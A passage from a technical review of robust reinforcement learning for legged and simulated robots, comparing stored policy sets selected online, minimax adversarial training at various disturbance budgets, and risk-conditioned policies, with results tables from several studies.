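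Easier tests could replace some of the dangerous ones. In *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, Iqbal and Kumar (2026) simulated Go2 robots and H1 humanoids with weakened motors, extra loads or slippery feet. Trying every hazardous terrain four times caused about 16 to 18 falls per robot. Two short tests on easier terrain caused fewer than 0.1 falls per robot and ranked the hazards about equally well. This was possible because a model had learned from 200 other damaged robots how results on the easier terrain predict results on the hazardous terrain. The tests assessed terrain for a fixed walking policy, but a designer could probably use the same idea to rule out some policies before the bandit starts.

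### Policies for different attacks

Zeng and Dixit's candidate policies differ in α, but nothing ensures that these levels are the most useful ones to store. In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) build a set in which each policy adds something the others lack. Their adversary alters the agent's observations, within a budget ε, but not the real state. Minimax training prepares one policy for the worst such attack, but the researchers wanted an agent that also does well when attacks are weak or absent.

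A policy is dominated, and not worth storing, if some random mixture of the other stored policies does at least as well under every attack. The returns below illustrate this.

| Policy | Return with no attack | Return under a strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 55 |
| D | 75 | 65 |

Neither A nor B alone beats C in both columns, but an agent that uses A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time averages 64 and 56, so C is dominated and can be left out. No mixture of A and B matches D in both columns. If the strong attack occurs in half the episodes, A and B each average 60 and D averages 70, so D is worth storing.

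The algorithm of Liu and colleagues adds one policy at a time. It trains a new policy and an attack together to maximize how far the new policy's return exceeds that of the best stored policy under the same attack. In the example, starting from A, it would add B, which leads by 60 points under the strong attack, and then D, which leads by 10 points when the attack comes half the time. The attack only has to expose a weakness in the current set, whereas minimax training uses the most harmful attack.

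The process stops when the largest remaining lead is at most δ, a tolerance the designer chooses. Liu and colleagues prove that this happens after finitely many iterations and that the best stored policy is then within δ of the best possible one under any attack. If every iteration has a single best solution and the process runs until no gap remains, the stored set is at most one policy larger than the smallest set with no gap. Even that smallest set can be very large. They construct a problem with two states and two actions where any set of fewer than 2ᴴ policies leaves a gap of at least a quarter of a point, where H is the number of steps per episode.

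These proofs assume that the algorithm solves each step exactly, which neural network training does not guarantee. In the main experiments, the researchers stored five policies. Each policy after the first started from the previous one's weights and trained for half as many steps as the first.

### What online selection can guarantee

Once deployed, the algorithm starts by choosing among the stored policies with equal probability. After each episode, it divides the return by the probability with which it had chosen that policy and adds the result to the policy's total. The division compensates for trying some policies less often than others. The algorithm then uses an exponential formula to give policies with higher totals a higher probability of being chosen. Because the choice stays random, the guarantee holds even if the attacker changes tactics after every episode, whereas the Go2's rule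 assumes stable conditions.

With K stored policies, T episodes and rewards between 0 and 1 at each of H steps, Liu and colleagues show that the expected regret per episode is at most

2H√(K log K / T) + gap,

where the gap is the most that the best possible policy can gain over the best stored one under any attack. With five policies and 800 episodes, the first term is about 20% of the highest possible return, and getting it down to 1% would take some 320,000 episodes. With 100 policies and 800 episodes, the term exceeds the highest possible return, so the bound gives no information.

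The stored set has to be small because no algorithm can guarantee low regret within a reasonable time when it searches all possible policies. In the proof, the attacker replaces every observation with the same meaningless one. The agent then has to find the right sequence of actions by trial and error, and with two actions and 20 steps there are about a million sequences. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker limited to small changes may not be able to replace observations this way, so the result may not apply to many real control tasks.

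The bound compares the agent with the best single policy for the whole period. When attacks come and go, an agent with low regret may still do worse than one that switched policies at the right moments.

### Results with and without attacks

Liu and colleagues tested their sets of policies on four simulated walking robots. The table compares them with WocaR-PPO, a single policy trained for the worst attack and reportedly the most robust earlier method on most of these tasks. Each cell gives the set's average return, followed by WocaR-PPO's. The weaker attack comes from an algorithm that has trouble finding the most harmful changes.

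| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Weaker attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3652, 3616 | 3653, 3633 | 2526, 2390 | 2896, 2579 |
| Walker2d | 6319, 4156 | 6309, 4244 | 6085, 3770 | 5803, 2722 |
| HalfCheetah | 7095, 6032 | 6297, 5969 | 5089, 5365 | 4411, 4269 |
| Ant | 5769, 5596 | 5630, 5558 | 4524, 3822 | 4312, 3164 |

The set did better than WocaR-PPO in every cell except HalfCheetah under the weaker attack. Without an attack, its lead on Hopper and Ant was only 1% to 3%, so caution was reducing WocaR-PPO's reward only slightly on those robots. On Walker2d, the set earned more under the strongest attack than WocaR-PPO did with no attack, which excess caution alone is unlikely to explain.

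The researchers suspect that the earlier methods often get stuck with mediocre policies, while their own search pushes each new policy to behave differently. They trained 21 agents per method, and the results above are for the median agent. In support of their explanation, the best WocaR-PPO agents did about as well as the best sets under the strongest attack, except on Walker2d, where the best set scored 6052 and the best WocaR-PPO agent scored 4239. The same comparison gives medians for the sets on Walker2d and Ant that differ from those in the main table (4239 instead of 5803 on Walker2d). Both match WocaR-PPO's best results, so they are probably copying errors.

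Online selection alone does not account for the improvement. Liu and colleagues applied the same selection rule to three policies from earlier methods, including WocaR-PPO, and their own set still did better in all but one comparison. Three of the new policies were enough to beat the earlier methods under the strongest attack, and seven did better than five.

For other attack budgets, the researchers tested only random noise. At low ε, the set earned slightly higher returns than two earlier methods on most robots and much higher returns on Walker2d. Its return also declined more slowly as ε rose, and at the highest budgets it still led on every robot except Hopper, where all three were nearly equal. These tests do not establish how the set would perform against a deliberate attack stronger than those in training.

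On Ant, the researchers also switched the strongest attack on and off, at regular intervals or at random. The selection probabilities shifted with the attack, and the set's average return stayed above that of the earlier methods. But the set already outperformed those methods both with and without the attack. Comparing the set with its best single policy, used throughout, would have shown how much switching between policies contributed.

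The selection rule needed up to 800 episodes to identify the best policy, and the returns in the table appear to leave out this period. If each episode took 20 seconds on a real robot, 800 would take more than four hours. The two minutes on the Go2 would cover about 500 episodes if each lasted ten control steps, so selection on the Go2 may have been fast largely because the rule scored very short stretches.

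Both selection rules also depend on measuring the reward correctly. Liu and colleagues' attacks alter observations but not the returns used for selection. Zeng and Dixit measured the Go2's velocity with cameras installed around the test area. Outdoors, the robot would have to estimate its own speed, and an error could make the rule select the wrong policy.

### A stored set or one conditioned policy

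Saving memory is rarely a reason to prefer one conditioned policy on a robot, since all six of the Go2's policies, with roughly 150,000 weights each, would fit in 4 MB. A conditioned policy such as ANYmal's offers any setting within its range, while a stored set offers only a few. The policies in a set can differ in more than caution, though, as when each one counters a different attack. A bandit could also choose among settings of one conditioned policy, but it would have to try every extra setting. Under the regret bound above, going from 3 settings to 20 requires about 18 times as many episodes for the same guarantee. A rule that assumed that neighbouring settings give similar results might need fewer.

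Stored policies are easier to test than a conditioned policy. Testing one policy against a failure limit of 1% takes 299 failure-free runs, so testing three takes about 900. A conditioned policy has a continuous range of settings, so the operator must either trust untested settings or use only the tested ones, which gives up the advantage of a continuous range. Adding a policy to a stored set also leaves the other policies and their test results unchanged, whereas retraining a conditioned network can change its behaviour at every setting.

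Testing each policy on its own doesn't cover switches between them. If the program changes policies mid-stride, the new policy starts from a posture it might never have reached by itself. An operator can include switches in the tests or allow them only when the robot is standing still, which would make trials longer and selection slower.

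## Training a separate minimax policy for each adversary budget

The program on the Go2 had to find a suitable policy by trial because it had no advance information about the ground. A designer who knows how large the disturbances can be does not need such trials and can use minimax training to prepare a policy for that adversary budget, ε. If the budget changes, the designer can train another policy. How well this works depends on how quickly a policy gets worse as the budget moves away from the one it was trained for, and on the resources each extra training run needs.

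### What the budget limits

Pinto and colleagues limited the force of the adversary's pushes. Later researchers let the adversary interfere with the robot's commands. In one of two methods by Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), the adversary's action has a fixed probability of replacing the robot's. In the other, the robot carries out a weighted average of the two actions. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lets the adversary change each part of the action by up to ε, where each part ranges from −1 to 1.

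A designer cannot carry a budget over from one of these methods to another, because the same number lets the adversary change a command by different amounts. With a weight of 0.1 on the adversary's action, a command of 1 can drop to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, while a command of 0 can move only as far as 0.1 or −0.1. With an additive budget of 0.1, the adversary can move either command by at most 0.1.

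Training an adversary network takes extra simulated experience, so Nie and colleagues do without one. They train a second critic that predicts the return on the assumption that every later action suffers the worst permitted change:

Q_adv(s, a) = r + γ × E[min over |δ| ≤ ε of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ)],

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the policy's next action and δ is the change. The algorithm searches for the worst δ in 15 to 20 small steps. The policy then maximises ωQ + (1 − ω)Q_adv, where Q is an ordinary critic's prediction for the policy's own action, Q_adv is the second critic's prediction after the worst change to that action, and ω lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The designer thus has to choose two settings before training, ε and ω. In a simple maze, ordinary training rolled a ball to its goal close along a wall, where a small error in the force could cause a collision. The new method kept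 the ball well away from the walls.

### Below, at and above the training budget

Nie and colleagues trained a policy for Walker2d, the simulated two-legged walker, at ε = 0.2 and tested it at other budgets. The table gives average returns under random noise and under the strongest attack they tried. For that attack, they trained a new worst-case critic against each finished policy.

| Test budget | Robust policy, noise | Robust policy, attack | Ordinary policy, noise | Ordinary policy, attack |
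|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4725 | 4725 | 3953 | 3953 |
| 0.1 | 4755 | 4099 | 3947 | 2492 |
| 0.2 | 4713 | 1172 | 3925 | 740 |
| 0.3 | 4547 | 827 | 3764 | 359 |
| 0.4 | 4462 | 351 | 3465 | 95 |

The robust policy, trained with an adversary budget of 0.2, lost 13% of its return to an attack at half that budget and 75% to one at the full budget. Training therefore did not make it safe against attacks up to 0.2. At the full budget it still outscored an ordinary policy by 432 points, but that lead is not much larger than the reported errors of about 300 on each figure.

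The researchers also trained policies at several budgets and tested them all at 0.2. Training budgets between 0.20 and 0.25 worked best. Within this range, policies trained at lower budgets did better against random noise and those trained at higher budgets did better against strong attacks, so a designer who expects a deliberate attacker might train slightly above the expected budget. The researchers did not report how a policy trained at 0.4 performs at 0.4, so it is unclear how much of the loss in the bottom rows retraining would recover.

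Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, ran a similar test in which an adversary applied a sideways force of at most 5 to the upper of two linked poles that a moving cart had to balance. They then replaced the adversary with a constant force. Lower costs are better, and the last column gives the lowest cost among six other methods at each force.

| Constant force | Cost, new method | Episodes ending in a fall (%) | Lowest cost, other methods |
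|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0 | 2.54 |
| 4 | 2.63 | 8 | 5.13 |
| 6 | 7.29 | 78 | 8.01 |

Here the policy performed well at forces below its budget and failed in most episodes above it. But a constant push is easier to resist than one that an adversary times, so the result at a force of 4 is probably better than the worst case there. The averages come from 20 training runs per method, and the small lead at 6 is marginally significant.

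The new method keeps a fixed limit on the force but discourages the adversary from always pushing at that limit. The adversary maximises the accumulated cost divided by the accumulated squared force, so doubling the force raises this ratio only if the cost more than quadruples. If a force of 1 causes a cost of 10 and a force of 2 causes a cost of 30, the ratios are 10 and 7.5, and the adversary uses the weaker push. If the stronger push topples the poles and causes a cost of 100, its ratio is 25, and the adversary uses it instead. This should make an overly large budget less harmful, although Lee and Lee did not vary the budget to check.

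Ordinary training with a random force at every step did surprisingly well. It uses no adversary, yet at forces of 0 and 2 it was the best of the other methods, ahead of the method of Pinto and colleagues. At forces of 4 and 6, Pinto's method was the best of the six.

### Performance when nothing is perturbed

The evidence is mixed on whether minimax policies do badly without an adversary, which matters to a designer deciding whether to avoid large budgets. Without disturbances, the best minimax policies that Pinto and colleagues trained earned 7% to 8% more than the best ordinary ones on two simulated robots and about 1% less on two others. The table shows undisturbed returns from the study by Nie and colleagues, who used the better of the two methods by Tessler, Efroni and Mannor for each robot.

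| Robot | Ordinary training | Older action-robust methods | Method of Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5548 | 705 | 6228 |
| Walker2d | 3953 | 2616 | 4725 |
| Hopper | 3155 | 2865 | 3618 |
| HalfCheetah | 9745 | 1461 | 12088 |

The older methods lost between 9% and 87% of the ordinary return. They used their inventors' recommended settings, so tuning might have reduced the loss. But Lee and Lee also found large losses. On a single pole with no disturbance, the two older methods had about 7 and 13 times the cost of ordinary training.

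The newer method earned 12% to 24% more than ordinary training, but most of this lead comes from how it combines the updates from its two critics, not from preparing for an adversary. These updates often push the policy's weights in opposing directions, and the algorithm removes the opposing part of each. Without this correction, the lead shrank to between −3% and 7%. Minimax training therefore need not reduce nominal performance much, and comparing risk conditioning only with the older methods would make it look better than it should.

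### Attacks that leave part of the reward

Instead of training at several budgets, a designer can vary the strength of the attacks within one training run. Schott and colleagues do this because the same attack can be harmless in an open field and fatal on a narrow bridge. Their adversary must leave a fixed fraction of the attainable reward within reach. Call this preserved fraction p. For every state and action, a permitted attack satisfies

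Q under the attack ≥ Q_worst + p × (Q_nominal − Q_worst).

Q_nominal is the highest return still attainable without attacks, and Q_worst is the highest return still attainable under the most harmful attacks within the budget. At p = 1 no attack is allowed to reduce the attainable return, and at p = 0 the adversary can use its full budget.

Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 10 without attacks and nothing under the worst ones, both in the field and on the bridge. With p = 0.6, every attack must leave the agent able to collect at least 6. In the field, a strong disturbance now might still leave 8, because the agent has room to recover, so the adversary may use it. On the bridge, the same disturbance would knock the agent off and leave nothing, while a weak one might leave 7, so the adversary has to use the weak one.

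The value of p also affects which route the agent takes. Roughly, the agent gives up the nominally better route if the worst-case gain exceeds p/(1 − p) times the nominal loss. Suppose the bridge returns 10 without attacks and 0 in the worst case, while a detour returns 8 and 4. Taking the detour then means a nominal loss of 2 and a worst-case gain of 4. At p = 0.6 the gain has to exceed 3, so the agent takes the detour. At p = 0.7 it has to exceed 4.67, so the agent crosses the bridge. The fraction p therefore sets how cautious the agent is and, like ε, has to be chosen before training.

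A larger budget does not always make this agent more cautious. If the budget is so large that the worst attack destroys all reward on every route, a detour gains nothing. The agent then follows the nominal route, though it may still learn to recover from disturbances. With a smaller budget, the worst cases differ between routes, and the agent can learn to prefer a safer one. On the grid where standard minimax planning kept the agent away from the goal, the version with p = 0.3 reached it.

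### Choosing the strength with a critic

In a large problem, nobody can calculate the best policy for every possible attack, so Schott and colleagues use a slowly updated copy of the current policy instead. They also train a critic that takes the attack's magnitude as an input. This critic predicts the return if the next attack has that magnitude and later attacks preserve the required fraction. A second critic, trained with constant magnitudes, provides the nominal and worst-case values.

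At each step, the algorithm checks 40 attack magnitudes, each three quarters of the one before, and finds the largest that leaves enough return. It then draws the actual magnitude from an exponential distribution with 99% of its probability below this limit, so the average attack is a little over a fifth of the limit. The occasional attack above the limit gives the critic data on strong attacks.

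The researchers tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with attacks on its observations. They trained an ordinary agent for 20 million steps, then trained copies of it for another 30 million steps under different attacks. The policies trained at one constant magnitude did well at that magnitude and poorly when the attack was much weaker or stronger. The policy trained with uniformly random magnitudes did well over a wider range. The policy trained with p = 0.6 earned more reward than the uniformly trained one at the tested magnitudes and with no attack.

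One policy covered disturbance magnitudes from 0 to 0.2 and had a better undisturbed return than the alternatives. The paper gives these results only in graphs, so it is unclear exactly how much undisturbed return the policy gave up. According to an appendix, policies trained for a particular magnitude sometimes did slightly better at that magnitude than the broad policy.

The study used one simulated robot and three training runs per setting, and the researchers tuned p = 0.6 and the budget on that same robot. They left attacks on the robot's movements to future work. The bridge problem involves such an attack if a disturbance pushes the agent off, so the trained networks have not yet been tested on the problem that best illustrates the method.

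### Giving the budget to the policy

In Schott and colleagues' experiment, the critic receives the attack's magnitude, but the policy receives neither the magnitude nor p. An operator who expects weak attacks therefore cannot make the policy less cautious. Any difference in its behavior under strong and weak attacks must come from its observations.

Wang, Chen and colleagues had already built an adjustable network for image classification in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (2020). They varied the weight that training gave to attacked images relative to unaltered ones, and supplied this weight to the network as an input. They reported that the single network was about as accurate as networks trained separately for each weight, and sometimes more accurate. The weight balanced accuracy on attacked images against accuracy on unaltered ones, so it was closer to the ω of Nie and colleagues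 than to ε. A classifier also makes one decision per image, whereas a robot's decisions affect what it encounters next.

A reinforcement learning policy could take ε as an input in the same way, but neither Nie and colleagues nor Schott and colleagues trained one. The method of Nie and colleagues seems well suited to it because their agent carries out its own actions during training, and the worst-case change appears only in the calculations that update the critic and the policy. Stored experiences therefore do not depend on ε, and the algorithm could draw a new ε for each one at every update, as the indoor robot's algorithm did with α. The critic and the policy would both need ε as an input, because the worst-case return depends on how the policy acts at that budget.

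An adjustable budget is useful only if different budgets call for different behaviour. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports results for Atari agents that hardly faced a trade-off between performance with and without an attack. In RoadRunner, the paper's agent scored 43,697 without an attack and 40,905 when an attacker could alter each pixel by 5/255 of its range. An ordinary agent scored 43,390 without an attack and zero even at 1/255. If one policy is nearly the best at every likely budget, the designer needs neither an adjustable setting nor a set of policies. The trade-off can return under stronger attacks. In Freeway, the score fell from about 34 to 27 at 20/255.

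### The cost of each additional budget

On Walker2d, Nie and colleagues' method took 5.4 hours to train on one graphics card, compared with 1.9 hours for ordinary training. Most of the extra time was spent searching for the worst action changes. Training for five budgets would take about 27 hours, or 270 hours with ten runs per budget, which is enough to tell good settings from lucky runs. The researchers also adjusted ε and ω for each robot, which multiplies the number of runs again.

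A risk-conditioned policy needs only one training run to cover its whole range of risk settings. In the indoor-robot experiment, that run used no more episodes or updates than training each single-level CVaR policy did. For five settings, even a run four times as long as a single-setting run would take less time than five separate runs. The saving grows with the number of settings, provided the network has enough capacity to learn them all.

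Retraining can also be made faster. The separate runs can go in parallel on different computers, and a new policy can start from an existing one instead of from random weights. For the sets of policies that counter different attacks, each run after the first was half as long, so five policies took as much training as three full runs. The total time hardly matters when each run takes minutes. Each of the Go2's policies took 15 minutes to train, so covering twenty budgets would take five hours on a single workstation.

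That reply is convincing when the designer learns the budget before the robot goes out, for example because each site has its own payload or floor. It does not help a drone that will reach a gap in one second. The designer would have to train and store a policy for every likely budget in advance, and the drone would still need a way to choose among them. A risk-conditioned policy also requires a choice, because an operator or a program must set α.

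The two approaches also need different knowledge. If a motor's data sheet gives a maximum error of 10% of the command range, the designer can train a minimax policy at an additive budget of 0.2, because the range from −1 to 1 is 2 wide, but no data sheet specifies α. A designer with records of how often various disturbances occur can reproduce those frequencies when training a risk-conditioned policy, whereas minimax training does not use them.

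Nie and colleagues acknowledge that they hold the strength constant within an episode, although it may vary in practice. A delivery robot may meet strong wind on one street and none on the next. A designer training a single minimax policy would have to set the budget for the windy street and accept any loss of performance elsewhere.

### Disturbances that training left out

A designer usually hopes that a robust policy will also handle disturbances it was not trained on. Pinto and colleagues trained policies with pushes, then tested them after changing the robots' mass and friction. Their policies earned more reward than ordinary ones in most of the combinations they tested, which supports their idea that errors in a simulator act like extra forces.

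Lee and Lee's results show a limit of this idea. The table gives costs for balancing a single pole after training with the adversary's force limited to 2.5. The last column gives the worst cost across 15 combinations of pole and cart mass, tested without any push.

| Training | No disturbance | Constant force of 6 | Worst change of mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Method of Pinto and colleagues | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
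| Method of Lee and Lee | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |

Training against pushes gave no clear protection against changed masses, or even against stronger pushes. Training with random masses gave the best result for mass and the worst for force. Variation between training runs could explain why Lee and Lee's method did worse than the best alternative in each column, but the results don't support relying on training with one kind of disturbance to prepare a policy for another.

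On the double pole, their method had the lowest cost of the six main methods for eight of nine combinations of pole masses. With a light lower pole and a heavy upper one, its cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for a method in which the adversary sometimes replaced the robot's action. Pinto's method had the highest cost in that case, 6.75. A policy that is robust on average can thus still handle a particular change badly.

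Risk conditioning cannot prepare a policy for disturbances that are absent from training either, but the designer can include a mix of masses, pushes and sensor errors in the training episodes. Minimax training needs a budget for each kind of disturbance, and the task may become impossible when several act at full strength at once.

### What the guarantees cover

For a small problem with known transitions, minimax planning is guaranteed to converge to the best worst-case return for the chosen budget. As Schott and colleagues recall, this is because each pass over the table multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ. Nie and colleagues prove similar results for attacks on actions. Exact versions of their updates never lower the policy's worst-case return, and they converge to the best policy. The calculations must be repeated for each new budget, but these guarantees hold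 each time.

The neural networks only approximate the critic, and the search for the worst change may miss it, so training does not carry out these exact updates. On Walker2d, the policy lost three quarters of its return at the budget it was trained for. This is compatible with the theorem, because even the best attainable worst-case return might be low. An operator therefore can't use the theorem to predict the return. Lee and Lee state that their ratio offers no formal guarantee.

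Nie and colleagues built their Atari agent so that changing every pixel by at most ε can change each action's score by at most ε. This guarantees that if the trained network scores the best action more than 2ε above the next one, no such change can reverse their order. A lead of 0.04, for example, protects the choice against changes of up to 0.02, or about 5/255. In the four Atari games, more than 99% of the agent's actions passed this check at ε = 1/255.

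The same network provides this check for every ε, so a larger budget requires a larger lead but no retraining. However, the check only covers attacks on observations in tasks with a short list of actions. It confirms that an attack would not change the action, but the action itself may be unsafe, such as driving into a wall.

None of the risk-conditioned robots has a comparable certificate, and the exact methods for CVaR apply only to small, known problems. Minimax methods therefore offer more to a designer who needs a proof for one known disturbance limit.

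### Testing against a new adversary

Random noise is a poor test of a minimax policy because it can make the policy look much more robust than it is. On Walker2d at ε = 0.2, noise reduced the robust policy's return by less than 1%, while the strongest attack reduced it by 75%.

*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows why the adversary has to train for long enough. It tested fixed driving policies against an adversary that learned to alter steering and acceleration. The ordinary policy started with a high reward and no collisions, but its performance dropped rapidly as the adversary learned. The policy trained by the method of Pinto and colleagues earned about the same reward as the ordinary one. A version in which the adversary's reward was not the exact opposite of the driver's had a lower failure rate.

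Even a well-trained adversary can miss the most harmful attack, so the lowest return found in testing may be higher than the true worst case. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* describes a more thorough test, which trains a new adversary against every finished policy and repeats this with ten random seeds. Five budgets would then require 50 adversaries, and each may take as long to train as a policy.

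A risk-conditioned policy would need the same adversarial tests at each setting the operator intends to use, because the most harmful adversary at α = 0.9 may exploit behavior that the policy does not show at α = 0.2. Conditioning therefore requires fewer training runs but not fewer adversarial tests, and could save little time overall where testing takes much longer than training.

### The missing comparison

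None of these minimax studies tested a risk-conditioned policy. Choi, Schneider, Yoo and their colleagues trained risk-conditioned policies and compared them with single-level policies, ordinary training or adjustable reward weights. Both approaches have been tested on simulated walkers, but with different rewards, disturbances and training times, so the published scores don't show which is better at a given budget.

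To compare the two approaches fairly, researchers would train minimax policies at budgets such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and a risk-conditioned policy in the same simulator. The conditioned policy's training would have to include disturbances of all these sizes. Because no formula converts ε into α, the researchers would need to pick the best α for each budget in preliminary trials, then evaluate the policy at that α in new trials. They should count the preliminary trials as part of the effort that conditioning requires.

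Researchers should also train one policy that takes the adversary budget ε as input and another, without that input, on randomly varied disturbances. Comparison with the first would separate the benefit of an adjustable policy from that of using CVaR. If the second matched the others at every budget, the adjustment would be unnecessary for that task. They should test every policy against both newly trained adversaries and milder disturbances, and report falls separately from return, because a walker can avoid falling under any attack by standing still.
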